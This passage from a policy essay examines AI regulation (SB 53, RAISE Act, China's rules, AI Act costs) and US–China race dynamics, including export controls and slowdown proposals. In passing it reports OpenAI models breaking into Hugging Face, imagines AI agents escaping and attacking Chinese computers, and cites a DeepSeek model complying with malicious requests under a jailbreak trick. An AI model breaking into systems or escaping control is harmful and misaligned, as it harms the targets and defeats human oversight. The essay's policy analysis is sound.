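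A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which left out SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect staff who raise concerns, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law has been in force since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still headquartered in San Francisco. We can't conclude from this that they would have stayed under SB 1047, which would have exposed them to much more expensive duties and lawsuits.

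New York's RAISE Act is an example of state standards converging because a stricter bill was weakened. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers had agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

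California's law, SB 53, spread to Washington too. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. SB 53 uses the same numbers and almost the same words. This is a California effect in that other lawmakers copied California. In Vogel's version, standards rise to the level of the strictest large market, but New York came down to California's level, and California had itself rejected a stricter bill. A widely copied standard can limit how strict other laws become as well as set a minimum for them.

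### China's rules on generative AI

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, although politicians who oppose regulation often argue that it will not hold its companies back. Neither Europe nor any American state had comparable rules for chatbots that early. A company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test their models with a bank of questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 services, and they have since added a requirement to label AI-generated content.

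Chinese companies need something like a licence before they can launch a chatbot at home, and they have still narrowed the gap with American companies. This counts against the claim that any pre-release check will make a country fall behind, although we don't know how fast they would have moved without the checks.

The rules also have a different purpose from the safety laws discussed above. The official reasons include national security and protecting the public, but much of the testing is meant to keep a model from producing forbidden political content, so a model could pass and still be good at hacking. Competition may also have affected the final text. A draft from April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted research and development that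 companies didn't offer to the public. China seems to have accepted some loss of speed in order to control information, while leaving its laboratories fairly free.

### What regulation costs

The best-known measurement concerns the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. In the paper's model of the app market, consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

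The loss is large even though hardly anyone used many of the apps the law removed, because nobody knows in advance which new apps will succeed. If one new app in a thousand becomes a hit, halving the number of new apps also halves the number of hits. The study doesn't put a value on the extra privacy. It also relies largely on comparing the store before and after the law, so other changes in 2018 could account for part of the effect. The findings are more relevant to start-ups that build apps on someone else's model than to companies that spend billions on training one.

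Product delays are easier to see. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 but to the EU only in July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones, and Apple blamed an EU law on competition between digital platforms. Meta's assistant took a year and a half to reach the EU, in a more limited form. The AI Act's high-risk rules can't have caused any of these delays, because they hadn't taken effect. The delays hurt European users more than the companies' position in a race, because the companies developed and launched their products elsewhere in the meantime.

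Estimates of the AI Act's own costs differ enormously:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | A company providing high-risk AI that already follows standard business procedures | Up to about €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases |
| Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, 2021 | A small or medium-sized company using high-risk AI | Up to €400,000 |
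| Center for Data Innovation, 2021 | The whole European economy over five years | €31 billion |
| European Commission, 2025 | Savings from its proposed changes to the Act | €297 million to €433 million |

The gap between €10,000 and €400,000 comes mostly from different assumptions about what a company already has in place. Researchers at CEPS, another think tank, had worked on the Commission's cost study. They objected that the higher figure included the cost of setting up a whole quality-management system, which many companies already have.

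The Commission admitted in 2025 that it had no reliable figures for the real costs, because most of the Act didn't apply yet. It surveyed companies that had volunteered to comply early and got 44 responses. A fifth of those that answered one question thought their costs would be at least 80% higher without technical standards, and 26.67% expected an increase of 20% to 50%. These percentages mean that either 15 or 30 companies answered the question, so the second group was four or eight companies. The Jacques Delors Centre criticises the savings estimates for the wider digital package as one-sided, because legal uncertainty and new loopholes could outweigh the savings.

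Even the Commission's highest figure for savings is less than €1 for each person in the EU. Paperwork costs on that scale could matter to a small company but are very unlikely to determine which country leads in AI. For a frontier developer, the main burden of regulation is delay, which does much less harm when rivals have to wait too, as in Gan's model. An estimate of what a rule costs one company is therefore a poor guide to what the same rule would cost if every country adopted it, and none of the estimates in the table covers that case.

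### The turn of late 2026

The American government has moved back towards reviewing models before release. In the spring of 2026 Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By July the government was close to a final framework, though *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) notes doubts about whether it was truly voluntary. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. As of October the government had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or what a company had to show to pass.

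OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The promises are voluntary, or "morally binding", as Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* puts it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the promises law.

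In December 2026 the White House task force on AI gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled. The Accord sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model, labs that are audited without such a limit give up part of the added safety to go faster.

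Congress had been slower. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on another bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By early December three more ambitious proposals were under discussion. The comparison below draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

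| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Requirement before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use too |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
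| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | The regulator could require them |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | One |

None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a common rule on speed, because it would let the regulator make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The regulator could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. But most of the Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If AI companies are right about how fast their models are improving, the limits would take effect after much of the danger they are meant to control had already emerged.

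These proposals count against the idea that governments in a race can only loosen their rules. Rivalry with China hadn't ended by December, yet the president who had revoked Biden's order was now reviewing models before release. The break-in at Hugging Face and the companies' own warnings had made the danger easier to see, and in several of the race models, seeing the danger more clearly is enough to make a competitor more careful. However, all three bills would bind only companies within reach of American law, so they don't settle how American companies would compare with foreign ones that continued at full speed.

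### Rules that hurt rivals

A leading company may support regulation because it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The simplest way to do this is with a rule that costs every company the same amount. If an annual audit and a safety team cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, while a company with $50 million pays 20%.

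Europe's privacy law had an effect of this kind, intended or not. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside technology firms that websites use for advertising and measuring their audience. Within a week of the law taking effect, websites used 15% fewer of these firms, mostly dropping smaller ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated by a standard measure. By the end of 2018, the number of firms they used had recovered.

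Lawmakers can answer much of this objection by exempting small companies from the most burdensome rules. SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, yearly audits and a published safety framework applied only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

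The companies' record also doesn't fit the idea that they simply want strict rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If heavy regulation mainly protected the leading companies, they should have welcomed the bill. But a company can also benefit from supporting a mild rule to prevent a strict one, and an override of state laws would be a good way to do that. Looser rules can also favour large companies. The Jacques Delors Centre warns that loosening European rules could entrench the foreign technology giants that already dominate those markets.

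Limits on speed can protect the leading company's position in a way that exemptions don't solve. Suppose the leader's best model has a capability of 100 and a follower's has 80. If the law lets each company improve by at most 10 a year, the follower will stay 20 behind as long as the leader improves by the full 10. If the law instead sets a ceiling of 110, a follower improving by 10 a year can reach the leader's level in three years. Both limits slow the frontier, but only the yearly limit protects the leader's position. Which limit a leading company supports could therefore be better evidence of its motives than its support for regulation in general.

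## Rivalry between the United States and China

A law that slowed every American AI company would leave Chinese companies free to continue at full speed. Many Americans therefore think slowing down is too risky for their country, and Leavy (2026) sides with Trump on this in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

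### The argument for staying ahead

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. He thinks that even if they avoided these risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, a limit that AI could remove.

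People who hold this view also see a lead as protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that a healthy lead would give democracies a margin for error, while a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution. Anthropic similarly expects that in a close race, companies would release models with less testing and governments would be reluctant to regulate. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead.

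The argument for faster deployment depends on three claims: that China is close behind and trying to win, that the winner would keep its advantage long enough to use it, and that a Chinese victory would be bad enough to justify the extra chance of disaster from hurrying.

### How far behind China is

The best Chinese models seem to be a few months behind the best American ones. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", and the UK AI Security Institute later estimated that open models were four to seven months behind. In a ChinaTalk interview in early 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build a model at or near the frontier, and one Chinese company, DeepSeek. Moonshot, another Chinese company, has since come close too.

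These estimates mostly compare models that outsiders can use. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are also starting to keep their best models private, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the advantage at tenfold and equates it to one to two years of progress. It estimates that the safety rules people were actually proposing would reduce the advantage by only 1% to 2%, so a tenfold advantage would still be about 9.8-fold.

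### What China is trying to win

Whether China is racing for superintelligence is less clear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China doesn't talk or behave in public as if it were. They also see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

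Anthropic thinks the Chinese government is highly motivated to lead in AI, citing tens of billions of dollars of state investment in AI and chips, and military plans that rely on AI to catch up with American forces. But Anthropic also describes China's AI+ policy, which prioritizes robots and the spread of AI through the economy and government. A government could want all of this without believing that whoever builds superintelligence first wins everything.

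Chinese companies may have different aims from their government. The head of Alibaba said in September 2025 that superintelligence was his company's ultimate goal. Companies can draw a country into a race even if its leaders never decided to enter one. Public statements are also weak evidence about secret programmes, so we can't rule out that China is racing in secret. There is good evidence that China is a close competitor in AI, but much weaker evidence that its government is trying to win the race that American politicians describe.

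### Chip controls and the pace of Chinese releases

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese labs also say a shortage of computing power is a main constraint, and they blame the export controls for it. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a commercial interest in tighter controls, but the executives have little reason to invent a shortage.

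The effect of chip controls on Chinese releases is harder to see. Moonshot published two strong models between July and early November 2026, and the UK institute's estimate of the gap shrank while the controls were in force. However, Moonshot had trouble serving new subscribers, which suggests that the controls may limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve more than how soon it can release a model.

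Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was possible because the law covered chip sales but not remote use. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for much of this remote use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access to American chips entirely.

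Nobody can yet say how close Chinese models would be to American ones if the export controls had never existed. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027 while American ones don't, that will be much better evidence of the controls' effect than we have now. The US government has loosened the controls several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either.

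### Whether a lead would last

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief in Washington that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence will win, because they can use the advantage strategically. A writer at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that the competition has a finish line. Anthropic also thinks it has none and expects a continuing contest for advantage.

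Bauschard asks what a country would be leading in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories and schools. A lead becomes dangerous when it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as disabling weapons through cyberattacks. Even with such a lead, a country would still have to build drones and train people to use them.

A lead might also disappear quickly. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or copy research secrets, and American labs are not on track to keep out a determined state. But the sharp acceleration that Toby Ord describes could multiply a short lead before anyone copied it, so the case for racing is much stronger for people who expect that acceleration.

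But those people also have more reason to fear a war. An overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. Bauschard cites a warning that Chinese leaders might then move against Taiwan or attack the American AI effort. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack is far from certain, since both countries have nuclear weapons and many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI improving itself rapidly.

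### Whether losing is worse than a higher risk of disaster

Suppose that by racing, the United States has an 80% chance of finishing ahead of China but a 20% chance of a disaster in which nobody controls AI. If it slows down, its chance of finishing first falls to 50% and the chance of disaster falls to 10%. Count an American victory as 1, a disaster as 0 and a Chinese victory as v:

racing = 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2v)

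slowing down = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v)

With these invented numbers, racing is better only if v, the value of a Chinese victory relative to an American one, is below about 0.66. Someone should want to race if they think a Chinese victory would be half as good, but to slow down if they think it would be three quarters as good.

The calculation assumes that disaster is equally likely whoever wins. Amodei thinks Chinese developers would be less careful, which would favour racing. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

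This is good evidence that Chinese models have been easier to misuse. It is much weaker evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of a superintelligence, because a model that refuses criminals may still pursue goals its developers never intended. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has had incidents of its own.

### When the winner loses too

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. People want to race because they think superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power. But if that is true, the other side has a reason to attack before the race ends, and hurrying makes it less likely that the winner can control what it has built. A government that did keep control might use its new power against its own citizens, so even an American victory might not save democracy.

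In their view, the two countries face a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, as in the earlier example where a lab got 50 if both were careful and 45 if it cheated. This depends on both governments taking loss of control seriously. A government that thinks the danger is small will still think the prize is worth racing for. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

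Since neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI, Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the model of risky races by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gives a reason for caution, because safer technology can tempt states to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

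Suppose a state values victory at 20, disaster at −100, and staying out at 0. At a 30% risk of disaster, launching its AI is worth −16 (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100), so it stays out. If safety research cuts the risk to 10%, launching is worth 8, so the state launches, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 10%. If the state would have launched anyway, the same research cuts the chance of disaster from 30% to 10%. Sharing safety research is therefore most clearly useful when the countries are already racing.

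### Race talk and the missile gap

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talking about an AI race could do harm even if no race existed, because governments that feel threatened are more likely to cut corners and less likely to cooperate. In 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel forced to race if it hears enough such talk.

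After Amodei's September essay, the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) published *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), which roughly means "Whether or not AI should brake, China always gets dragged in". The Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed similar complaints in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). These complaints don't show that China sped up. If American policy has pushed China to compete harder, the chip controls are a more likely cause than the speeches, though researchers would struggle to separate the effects of the two.

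The "missile gap" of around 1960 is a clearer case of a country racing because of a false estimate. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was about to have ten times as many. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which was still too high. The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

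Better information showed early enough that the missile gap was false, but by then the programme had supporters and was hard to stop. The United States was also guarding against what the Soviet Union might build next. The current gap in AI is easier to check, since anyone can test a published Chinese model, but satellites cannot photograph a model that a lab has trained and not released. China really is close behind in AI, so the missile gap is a better warning about exaggerating a rival's intentions than about exaggerating its ability.

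### Two ways to spend a lead

Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both countries would otherwise progress at the same speed. If the Americans slow to half speed, China draws level after 12 months. American models are then where they would have been after six months at full speed, so the slowdown has delayed them by six months. Whatever speed the Americans slow to, they can't delay their models by more than their six-month lead before China catches up.

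Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, but the United States' present lead is too short to allow that much time. Anthropic wants the United States to build a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Amodei's plan therefore relies partly on a lead that doesn't exist yet. In his November essay, he again rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping the chip controls.

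An American slowdown might shrink the country's lead more slowly than this if Chinese companies depend on American advances. *America First* suggests that a slowdown could also delay the development of open models in the rest of the world, though the essay calls this speculation. If half of China's progress came from copying American companies, halving the American pace would slow China to three quarters of its speed. The six-month lead would then last 24 months and allow a 12-month delay.

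Parrack thinks the United States has enough of a lead in computing power to slow down. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as these figures imply, the American lab could match its rival's pace with 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. But if American research is that much faster, the gap should be widening, and the UK institute's figures show it narrowing. Copying may explain why, in which case better security would matter more than extra computing power.

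The AI Futures Project wants the United States to use its lead to obtain an international agreement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

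Lifland estimates that domestic measures would have small effects by comparison. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using new models for AI research, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if the company maintained it throughout the takeoff. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These are median results from an uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low.

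An early pause uses up the United States' lead fastest. If the lead is six months and talks take a year, China could overtake the United States before the talks finish, so it would have a reason to keep talking without agreeing. Lifland's fallback works only if someone recognises in time that the talks have failed. Amodei's approach protects the lead for longer, but China has less reason to trust a country that slows down only as much as it can without losing its lead. The choice between the two approaches depends mostly on how much time safety work requires. The United States might manage alone with a larger lead if one more year is enough, but only an agreement could provide ten years.

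### What the two governments have agreed

Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September 2026 and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted limits (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House told reporters that they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Amodei praised the White House's fact sheet on the visit for its steps towards an incident hotline.

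The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that a person chooses each target, or only that someone approved the system months earlier. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when the White House published their agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

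The governments have announced nothing that limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other's work. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, and China thought the attack was deliberate. But each country learns through the channel only what the other chooses to report, so neither can use it to check whether its rival is holding back. Amodei told CBS in September that everyone should eventually agree on a speed limit for AI, but said he didn't know whether this was possible, because the military advantage of being ahead is so great.
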